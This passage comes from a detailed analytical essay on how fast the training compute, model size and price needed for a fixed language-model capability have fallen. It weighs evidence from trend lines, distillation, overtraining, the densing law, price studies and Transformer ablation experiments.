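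The level at 45 has a large effect on that average, which falls to about 25-fold without it under the same weights. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less, and Scher points out that nobody made that much algorithmic progress in a week. Without Grok 3, the slope is still above 3,000-fold. The line also covers only seven months, so its yearly rate is an extrapolation. Epoch AI mentions a more extreme case: GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that would be a 5¹²-fold fall in a year, or about 240 million-fold.

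Scher concludes from the checks in the last column that outliers aren't the main reason for the high rates, because the lowest results mostly stay high. This is convincing for the levels at 15, 20 and 30, where every result is between 8-fold and 33-fold. At 10, 35 and 40, removing a single model can change the rate by a factor of several hundred or more, so those lines are very weak evidence on their own. The levels also aren't independent, because GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model on all four of the lowest lines. This is because the data include hardly any weaker models from before 2023. A model trained with less compute probably reached 5 points earlier. If so, the line for that level starts too high and falls too steeply.

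Errors in the compute figures also matter more than usual, because the method picks out the models with the lowest compute. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, partly because the database listed the wrong compute for two small models. Using only the "confident" compute estimates gives a median of 13-fold and a weighted mean of 47-fold.

Several readers disputed the result in the comments. One argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove it, since both developers are thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter still objected that a method whose results range from about 1-fold to many thousands depends too much on choices that shouldn't matter. Scher agreed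 that the exact number isn't reliable, but replied that even the low end of his results was mostly above the threefold rate he used to believe in.

Later models may also score higher on the index partly because developers are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and because test questions leak into training data over time. Later models are more likely to reason at length before answering, which raises their scores, and Scher took each model's score at its highest reasoning setting. He regards reasoning as a real improvement in method. That seems right, but the extra compute used at inference offsets some of the saving in training compute. There is also no good estimate of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1. If it took less than Grok 3, the line for 45 should have started earlier and lower.

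Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. His most persistent critic agreed that 3-fold a year is too low. The trend lines support that conclusion, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 10-fold from 60-fold a year.

### Two Qwen models compared

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by his calculation, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10²³. In its thinking mode, the newer model does better on most tests with an eleventh of the training compute. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, a reduction of that size should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits his trend.

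However, the newer model got its reasoning ability by distillation. The teacher may have been Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose pre-training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If so, adding all of that compute to the student's total would reduce the saving from 11-fold to 1.6-fold. Dividing it equally among the six models that Alibaba distilled this way would leave a saving of about 5.5-fold.

Distillation in post-training can't be the main explanation, because Scher also compared the two base models, before any post-training, and found them very close. The mixture-of-experts design and better training text more likely caused most of the elevenfold saving. Qwen2.5 models wrote some of the new text, so a teacher still contributed.

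Thinking mode increases inference compute. Qwen3-30B-A3B generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. It still used only about 30% as much compute as the older model because it has 3 billion active parameters instead of 72 billion.

Scher did not sort the other record holders into distilled and undistilled models. One of them, EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, strongly affects the steep line for 25 points, which begins with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Very small models like EXAONE are the most likely to have been distilled, so distillation may well account for part of his slopes, but his analysis gives no way to tell how much.

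### Estimates with and without distilled models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did try to separate the two groups. Few models have taken the same tests over several years, so they first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. If a model has capability q and a benchmark has difficulty d, the predicted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s×(q − d)))

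where s depends on how much the questions in the benchmark vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute C:

q = k × ln C + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, b was calculated for every model, and it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

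That calculation leaves out models known to be distilled. The figure is about 5 when they are included. The table compares these results with other versions of the analysis.

| Version | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Most capable models, with distilled ones | 5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Models with the best methods (highest b), without distilled ones | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
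| Most capable models, k estimated from all models | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Lines through record holders | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 |

The difference between the first two rows is within rounding error, which is one reason not to conclude from them that distillation hardly matters. When Ho and colleagues added the distilled models, they could also use the Qwen2.5 family, which lowered k to 0.1625, and b rose by about 0.3 a year. With those rounded figures, the formula gives a factor of 6.3, slightly more than without the distilled models.

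The comparison is also poorly suited to detecting the effect. Distilled models are mostly smaller, cheaper versions of frontier models and seldom set capability records, so including them adds few points to a trend based on the most capable models. Their effect should be clearer among the models with the highest b, but the rates there also barely changed (from 8-fold to 9-fold with the Llama value of k, and not at all with the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 values). This result is somewhat better evidence, but it comes from the same small dataset.

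The group without distilled models probably contains some, because developers often don't disclose a teacher. Ho and colleagues suggest that even a frontier model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They also couldn't say how much synthetic text many recent models had trained on, or how much should exclude a model from the group.

Uncertainty in k also affects both rows. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the compute needed falls 4.5-fold a year using the Llama 2 value for k of 0.20, and 12-fold using the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out. An effect of distillation would have to be very large to be distinguishable from this uncertainty. Estimating k from all the models instead gives narrower intervals but biases the rate downward. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods,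 so this approach attributes to compute some of the gains that came from the methods.

Even if distillation greatly reduces training compute, it may not change the slope of the trend. If every small model in the data had a teacher that cut its training compute by the same factor, the trend line would be lower but fall at the same rate. Distillation speeds up the measured trend only while developers are using more of it or getting better at it.

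In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold each year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". None of the estimates fully covers post-training, and developers rarely publish compute figures for it.

### How overtraining affects the trend

Leaving out the compute used for teacher models makes newer small models appear to need less training compute than they did. Overtraining has the opposite effect on the trend, because a series based on training compute includes the extra training but not the compute saved when running the model.

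For example, such a series would show no progress between Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B, whose base versions perform about equally well and took similar compute to train. But Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, and the older model on about 1,300. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts each model's loss from its size and amount of training text. A compute-optimal model would need 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the loss predicted for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the loss predicted for Qwen3-8B. Alibaba therefore got the same performance from a combination of size and text that the formula equates to half as much compute-optimal training. That is a twofold gain in about seven and a half months, or roughly threefold a year, and none of it appears in the raw compute figures. The size of the gain is very approximate, because both models are far outside the range of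 training runs used to fit the formula.

As with distillation, overtraining affects the slope only if its amount changes over time. Suppose a line starts with a compute-optimal model and ends two years later with one that took 5.5 times as much training compute as a compute-optimal model of the same capability, like the earlier example of 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The line would understate the yearly gain by a factor of √5.5, or about 2.3, so a measured 16-fold gain would be about 38-fold with compute-optimal training. The real effect on Scher's lines is probably smaller, since a heavily overtrained model is included only if it still beats the previous record.

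The 2024 study largely avoids this problem because its formula treats model size and training text separately, and so predicts little gain from extra tokens in a small model. Scher's lines and the Rosetta Stone analysis use only total compute. There is no reason to expect that, in either of them, the effect of leaving out the teacher's compute cancels the effect of overtraining. Correcting for both would require the teacher's compute and the student's token count for each model, and for many models at least one of these is secret.

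### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher used his estimate to predict that by September 29, 2026, the least training compute used for any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic from the comments predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

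The forecast has come due, but it can't be settled as written because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Artificial Analysis made the index much harder in version 4.0, and the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat. In August 2026, the highest score on version 4.1.1 was 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so no model would have qualified. On September 4, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and another update replaced two more tests shortly before the forecast came due. The current version, 5.0.1, has nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

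A fair test would score DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp again on a newer version and look for the model that matched it with the least compute. However, few models have scores on the latest version, 5.0. At the start of November, Raschka (2026) found totals for only 15 of the 110 language model designs in his gallery.

Small models have improved a great deal since the forecast. Willison (2026) notes that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index in August, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. The best open model scored 42 when version 4.0 of the index came out, so the Qwen model very probably beats DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, although the index has changed since then.

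That still wouldn't confirm the forecast. If Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8 27B on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the Qwen3 models, the training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took. With 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a model of that size could train on only 1.2 trillion tokens. A model with 3 billion active parameters could train on about 10.6 trillion, so the forecast is more likely to have come true for a model of that kind. However, nobody seems to have published both a comparable score and a training compute figure for one.

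## Trends in the size and price of models at a fixed capability

Developers often keep training compute secret, but they publish the size of most downloadable models, and companies that sell access to a model usually post a price. Analysts therefore also track the size and price of models with a fixed capability.

Overtraining reduces the model size needed to reach a given capability. In the earlier example, switching from the compute-optimal model to the overtrained 8-billion-parameter model that matches it appears as a 5.5-fold loss of efficiency in a training-compute series and a 4.2-fold gain in a size series. Distillation also lets a smaller model match the capability of a larger one, and the student's size is the same however much of the teacher's compute an analyst counts toward the student's training.

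Price tends to follow size, because a smaller model takes less compute per token. Buyers don't see what the developer spent on extra training or on a teacher model. The developer may try to recover those costs through its prices, but other companies that host open models never paid them, and competition between hosts pushes prices toward the cost of serving.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare models of different sizes by what they call capability density:

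density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score. Density is the ratio of effective to actual parameters, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find the effective number of parameters, Xiao and colleagues trained small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They fitted a formula that predicts the loss on benchmark answers from model size and training tokens. Most models this small can only guess at the benchmark questions, so they used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, which converts loss into a score. They then used both fits in reverse to calculate how many parameters a reference model would need to reach a given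 score. In this calculation, they assumed 1 trillion training tokens for every reference model.

"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The paper compares 29 open base models, before any post-training, released since Llama 1 in February 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding. The highest density doubled about every three months, or grew 12- to 14-fold a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, did about as well as Mistral 7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters.

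Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training text. Their measure can't separate the effect of more text from that of better text, because the reference model is always trained on 1 trillion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of more text alone. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the reference methods on 15 trillion tokens would have the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be 2.9 without any improvement in method, but training it would take fifteen times as much compute as training it on 1 trillion tokens.

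Longer training probably doesn't explain all of the rise in density. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1 and the best models of 2024 reached about 3, a more than thirtyfold rise, but the calculation accounts for only about a threefold rise. Better training text, better model designs and distillation could all have contributed to the rest. Gemma 2 9B, one of the two models that Xiao and colleagues name as reaching 3, was trained with a teacher model, and its density doesn't account for the teacher's compute. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test questions may also have raised some scores.

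They conclude that distillation usually fails to raise density. Of the pruned or distilled models they checked, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its larger relative. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Gemma 2 2B and a 4-billion-parameter Minitron model were all less dense. They suspect developers hadn't trained these small models for long enough.

That explanation is hard to believe for Llama 3.2 1B, which trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. A more likely cause is that the measure gives larger models higher densities when training is long. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a density of only 1.5 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 9 trillion tokens with the reference methods, compared with 2.9 for the 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion, because the smaller model's size limits what it can gain from more text. In any case, measuring the effect of distillation requires comparing the student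 with a model of the same size trained without a teacher, rather than with its teacher.

The densing law also depends on what the benchmarks test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports the results of testing factual knowledge in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 15 points a year. It rose by 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models therefore seem to have improved much more in reasoning and use of language than in how many facts they hold. Gemma 4 E2B, which beats Gemma 3 27B in mathematics but not on MMLU-Pro, fits that pattern.

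### The price of a benchmark result

Prices can fall faster than model size, since sellers also benefit from better chips and software. Xiao and colleagues found that the cheapest model able to outperform GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold fall, or about 28-fold a year. They attribute part of the fall to more efficient serving software.

Comparing prices per token can overstate the savings when newer models use more tokens, as Qwen3-30B-A3B did. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but generates seven times as many tokens, the buyer saves only 30%.

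Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this problem by estimating what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's records, and the lowest price anyone charged for that model from archived Artificial Analysis pages. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

log(cost) = c₀ + c₁ × log(s/(1 − s)) + c₂ × t

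where s is the model's score as a fraction and t is the time in years. The coefficient c₂ gives the trend in cost at a constant score, so the cost falls each year by a factor of e^(−c₂). In the main version, they dropped any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. The table shows the yearly fall as a factor, with 90% confidence intervals. A factor below 1 means that the cost rose.

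| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Practice AIME problems | SWE-bench Verified (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best value for money | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) |
| Best value, open models only | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | Too few models |
| The same, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) | Too few models |
| All open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 0.85 (0.4 to 1.7) | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.6) | Too few models |

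Gundlach and colleagues summarize the first row as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. Some of that fall could come from sellers cutting their profits. Anyone can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and the price trend for open models should mostly exclude the effect of growing competition. After also removing the fall in hardware costs, they attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithmic progress, which they define broadly enough to include better data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation.

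Gundlach and colleagues' hardware adjustment contains a small error. They assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, but according to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar improves by about 30%, so cost falls by 23%. Correcting this makes the remainder about 3.5-fold on both tests.

The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the trend on GPQA Diamond disappeared. Excluding models that offer worse value than an earlier one removes many of the cases in which cost rose, which raises the estimate. They defend the exclusion on the grounds that a buyer who cares about cost would ignore those models, and that the models' developers may have been aiming at something else, such as speed. This is reasonable for measuring what buyers can get. But the threefold figure describes the best-value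 open models on two tests, with intervals from about 1.4 to 8, and shouldn't be generalized to all small models.

The rate of decline also varied with the score. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest range. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be because the more capable models made heavier use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record holders grew larger and their reasoning grew longer.

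### Other price series

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In the underlying analysis, Cottier and colleagues found that the price fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark score the model has to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found slower declines, which they attribute to counting the extra tokens, starting a year later and including nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark.

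A later Epoch AI estimate, by Emberson and Roodman, does account for the number of tokens. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given performance with any model, reasoning setting or token limit, and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's newsletter gave the same rate in September 2026. This matters because Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer answers, which could make them permanently expensive to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

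Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in price, using a method that economists apply to computers and other fast-improving products. He estimates how price varies with capability across all the models on sale, and how that relationship shifts from month to month, rather than following the cheapest model above some threshold. He used 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% when he handles errors in the capability scale differently or leaves out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data.

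Almost all of this decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The prices of existing models fell by only 7% a year. Half of the decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, the small versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, account for about two-thirds of the September fall. The smallest version of GPT-4.1 accounts for about two-thirds of another large fall, in May 2025. Cheap, small versions of large models therefore contributed a lot to the decline, although Zhu's data can't show whether OpenAI distilled them.

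Zhu's 1.7-fold annual decline is an average over the whole market, which will usually fall more slowly than the price of the cheapest model at a given capability, the quantity behind Gundlach and colleagues' 5- to 10-fold figure. But when Zhu looked only at the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price still fell only 1.6-fold a year for the lower of two thresholds and 2.3-fold for the higher. Zhu's later study period may explain some of the gap. The low thresholds may also contribute, since Gundlach and colleagues also found slow declines at low scores.

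The evidence on price per task is weaker. Zhu reported a trend in his first version but withdrew the result in the November 2026 version because the data don't establish it. Artificial Analysis had made only one count of the tokens each model needed, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month. The estimated price per task rises or falls depending on the method and the starting month, and every interval includes zero. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold fall, so they can't confirm or refute it.

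### Does distillation explain the fall in price?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the threefold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress* and proposes distillation as its main cause. Developers keep improving their largest models and can use each new one to train a better small model. Small models then reach a quality that used to require a large one.

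The rest of his post gives reasons to doubt that two of the alternatives could produce threefold gains every year. He estimates that changes to the learning algorithm after the Transformer have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He also argues that tuning software to particular chips can't produce exponential gains indefinitely, because no chip can exceed full utilization.

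The argument is plausible, but Byrnes doesn't measure how much distillation contributes, and he says he wrote the post quickly and isn't an expert on the subject. His estimate for learning algorithms concerns training, while the threefold figure concerns the cost of running models. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, can cut running costs by more than they cut training compute. He also doesn't discuss overtraining, although the 4.2-fold reduction in size in the earlier example is equivalent to about sixteen months of a threefold yearly decline.

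A commenter on the post objected that distillation gives small models a one-time gain when developers first adopt it. After that, both the old and the new small models are distilled, so unless the method itself improves, the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash (Google's smaller models) should be about as large as that from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

Byrnes replied that he expects a 50-billion-parameter student of Claude Opus 4.5 to be better than a student of the same size taught by an earlier Opus model. If so, a developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach some benchmark score with the older teacher, but only 40 billion with the newer one. The model needed for that score would get smaller and cheaper as teachers improve, even if nobody changes the distillation method. The commenter accepted this and added that such gains come largely from data.

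The two positions are compatible, because the size needed for a fixed score can keep falling even if small models improve only as fast as large ones. Observed trends don't show how small models would have improved without teachers, as a hypothetical example illustrates.

All the numbers in this table are invented. Suppose each doubling of a model's parameters adds 5 points to its score, and the best large model gains 5 points a year. Developers begin distilling in year 1, and from then on small student models also gain 5 points a year.

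| Year | Large model's score | Score of a 10-billion-parameter model (distilled from year 1) | Parameters needed to score 50 with the best available method | Parameters needed to score 50 without a teacher, if new methods help models of every size | Parameters needed to score 50 without a teacher, if only large models improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 40 | 40 billion | 40 billion | 40 billion |
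| 1 | 75 | 55 | 5 billion | 20 billion | 40 billion |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 2.5 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| 3 | 85 | 65 | 1.25 billion | 5 billion | 40 billion |

If new methods help models of every size, the commenter is right about what distillation contributes. Distillation cuts the model size needed for a given capability to a quarter in year 1, and the advantage stays fourfold. The required size then halves every year with or without a teacher, so distillation doesn't change how fast it falls.

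If instead the large models improve only because developers spend more compute on them, small models without teachers make no progress, and the advantage of distillation grows from 8-fold to 16-fold and then 32-fold. In that case Byrnes is right, and distillation from ever better teachers causes the whole decline.

Comparing large models with their distilled students, such as Gemini Pro with Gemini Flash, can't show whether small models would have improved without teachers. Testing this would require a series of small models trained without teachers on human-written text, using each year's best methods and the same amount of training. Nobody seems to have published such a series.

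The evidence from earlier sections differs between skills. The capacity gap in the Apple experiments suggests that Byrnes's assumption about students of a fixed size may fail when developers only match a teacher's probabilities. His explanation fits reasoning better, as the distillation of Qwen3-8B suggests. But QwQ-32B relied mainly on reinforcement learning, so small models can improve at reasoning without ever-stronger teachers. The trend probably has several causes, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

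### If the largest models stopped improving

Suppose the large model in the invented example stays at 80 points after year 2. If small models improve only through their teachers, a student will still need 2.5 billion parameters to score 50 in every later year.

If new methods help models of every size, the outcome depends on why the large model stopped improving. Small models would stop improving too if developers had run out of new methods. But if developers had stopped training larger models because of the expense and were still finding better methods, the size needed would fall to 1.25 billion parameters in year 3 and keep halving, at least until small models matched their old teacher.

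A real series wouldn't stop so abruptly. Developers take time to distill a new large model, so small models would keep improving for a while. Developers could also train them for longer or find better ways of distilling, though a student rarely does much better than its teacher. Prices would also keep falling by perhaps a quarter each year as hardware improved, even if no small model did.

The effect would probably be greatest for the most advanced capabilities. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell 31-fold a year for scores that only the strongest models had reached, and 1.7-fold a year for scores that many cheap models could already match. If the largest models stopped improving, no new capabilities would enter the first group. Today's most advanced capabilities would keep getting cheaper for some time, but the yearly fall in their prices would then probably slow toward 1.7-fold.

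## Whether the gains are confined to small models

Overtraining and distillation clearly help a developer match an existing model with a smaller one, but their value to a developer trying to build the best model yet is less clear. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho argues that distillation saves compute only up to the level of an existing teacher model. If so, some of the fast progress in small models has no counterpart at the frontier.

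### How distillation bends the capability curve

Ho argues that distillation shifts the curve of capability against training compute only below the teacher's level. The curve for distilled models rises early, then flattens as it approaches that level. To exceed it, a developer needs as much training compute as they would without distillation.

The formula from the Apple study by Busbridge and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the gain from distillation varies with student size. In this table, every student trains on 20 tokens per parameter with the same teacher, which has 8.6 billion parameters and a loss of 2.00, and took 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. The last column shows the compute ordinary training would need to reach the distilled student's loss, as a multiple of the student's own training compute.

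| Student's parameters | Student's training compute (FLOP) | Loss without a teacher | Loss with the teacher | Compute needed without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.375 | 2.277 | 2.5 times |
| 2 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.233 | 2.168 | 2.0 times |
| 4 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.108 | 2.080 | 1.4 times |
| 8 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1.999 | 2.025 | 0.7 times |
| 16 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 1.903 | 2.005 | 0.2 times |

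The saving disappears when the student's training takes roughly half as much compute as the teacher's did. Beyond that point, a developer would get a better student by training it without the teacher. The last row extrapolates past the largest model in the study, but the rows above it already show the pattern. An analyst who multiplied a frontier developer's compute budget by the 2.5-fold saving measured on the smallest student would overestimate the model that distillation can produce.

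A better teacher raises the ceiling on a distilled model's performance, and the ceiling isn't completely rigid. Phi-4, for example, beats its teacher GPT-4o on some tests. The teacher doesn't have to be a larger model either. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes distillation from more thinking time to less. A developer can let its best model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the same model or its successor to reach them more directly. This could raise the ceiling, but generating the training examples takes a lot of inference compute, which the 6ND rule for training compute doesn't count.

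### Overtraining in the largest models

Ho's argument doesn't apply to overtraining, which doesn't require another model. At a given token ratio, the extra training compute is about the same multiple at every scale, so a heavily used large model can gain as much from overtraining as a small one.

Developers of the largest models seem to overtrain them too, but it is uncertain by how much. Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor Han claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to Chinchilla, but they give no source. The figure probably comes from Patel's interview with Reiner Pope on the podcast, in which Pope worked it out on a blackboard.

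Pope assumed that total cost is lowest when a developer spends about equally on pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users. A served token takes a third as many operations as a training token, but he guessed that chips are only about 30% as efficient when serving, so the two cost about the same. On these assumptions, a model should train on about as many tokens as it will serve. Pope guessed that a frontier model handles 50 million tokens a second for two months, or more than 200 trillion in total. He also guessed that it has 100 billion active parameters, for which the Chinchilla ratio would give 2 trillion training tokens, so his estimate is about 100 times the Chinchilla amount. Patel had heard that one model trained on 150 trillion tokens, but said this wasn't well sourced.

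The equal-spending rule is only a rough guide. Sardana and colleagues' method directly finds the cheapest combination of model size and training length. Using the refitted Chinchilla formula and Pope's guesses about size, traffic and chip efficiency, it gives about 76 trillion training tokens for a 100-billion-parameter model, or 38 times the Chinchilla amount. If the model also generates 200 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, the optimum rises to about 60 times the Chinchilla amount. The true optimum may be lower, because Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted to ordinary token ratios overestimate the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios. Overtraining by a factor of several dozen therefore seems economically sensible, but that doesn't show that developers do it.

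Published token counts are better evidence. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B-A22B on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 1,600 per active parameter, or 80 times the Chinchilla ratio. Counting all parameters, it is about 150 per parameter, or 8 times the ratio. The Chinchilla models were all dense, so the study doesn't show which count to use for a mixture-of-experts model. For Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model, the factor is about 12. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also describes models as consistently smaller and more overtrained than compute-optimal ones, and attributes this to developers wanting cheap inference, but it calls its evidence on that point circumstantial.

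If a frontier developer did train a 100-billion-parameter model on 200 trillion tokens, the refitted formula implies that the run used about six times as much compute as a compute-optimal model would need to reach the same loss. The compute-optimal model would have about 430 billion parameters and need more than four times as much compute to run. The developer could therefore get a better model from the same training budget if it were willing to pay more to serve it. These estimates depend on the formula holding far outside the range of the original experiments.

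### Large models that learned from other models

Ho thinks distillation probably matters less for frontier models than for small ones, though he isn't sure. It could still help at the frontier, and he speculates that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5. A developer could use a large, expensive model to give a smaller one most of the larger model's capability, then use reinforcement learning to make the smaller model surpass its teacher.

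Two mid-sized models, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student, also learned from larger models. DeepSeek's student scored well below its teacher, R1, on the 2025 AIME, as expected from the ceiling argument.

Ho's ceiling argument is harder to apply to Qwen3-235B-A22B, Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, which learned partly from text written by weaker Qwen2.5 models. The argument concerns a student that imitates its teacher, whereas Alibaba mixed the older models' text with a great deal of other data. Rewriting and selecting a model's text can also make it more useful than that model's ordinary output. However, Alibaba doesn't report how the large model would have performed without the Qwen2.5 text.

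Ho also observes that the capabilities of the best models rose in the year before he wrote, although their training compute grew little. He thinks the most likely reason is better data. If he is right, the largest models and small models share at least one source of progress.

### Design changes tested without a teacher

Better network designs need no teacher, so they could in principle improve models of every size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested several of these designs by training a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reversing one improvement at a time, and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed loss. They trained all their models on a sample of C4.

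Most changes improved training efficiency only a little. A newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, made training 1.17 times as efficient, and a better way of encoding word order made it 1.44 times as efficient. Changes to the learning-rate schedule improved efficiency by less than 5%. The largest gains were 1.87-fold, from moving a step that keeps the signals in a stable range and from using a newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

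The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together to imitate the original 2017 Transformer. Based on their separate tests, they expected efficiency to fall by a factor of 3.4, but it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Multiplying the gains reported for individual improvements will therefore overestimate the total.

Changing from the older LSTM design to the Transformer mattered much more, and its benefit grew with scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the part of the loss above the irreducible level falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer and all the other tested changes together gave a factor of 7.9 over the LSTM. Multiplying this by estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2), better datasets (3) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6) brings the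 total to 76. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the frontier in 2023. Extrapolated to that scale, the change from LSTM to Transformer gives a factor of 352 on its own. Multiplying by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction to the balance of model size and training text, and by 2.6 for changes that don't depend on scale, gives a total of about 3,360.

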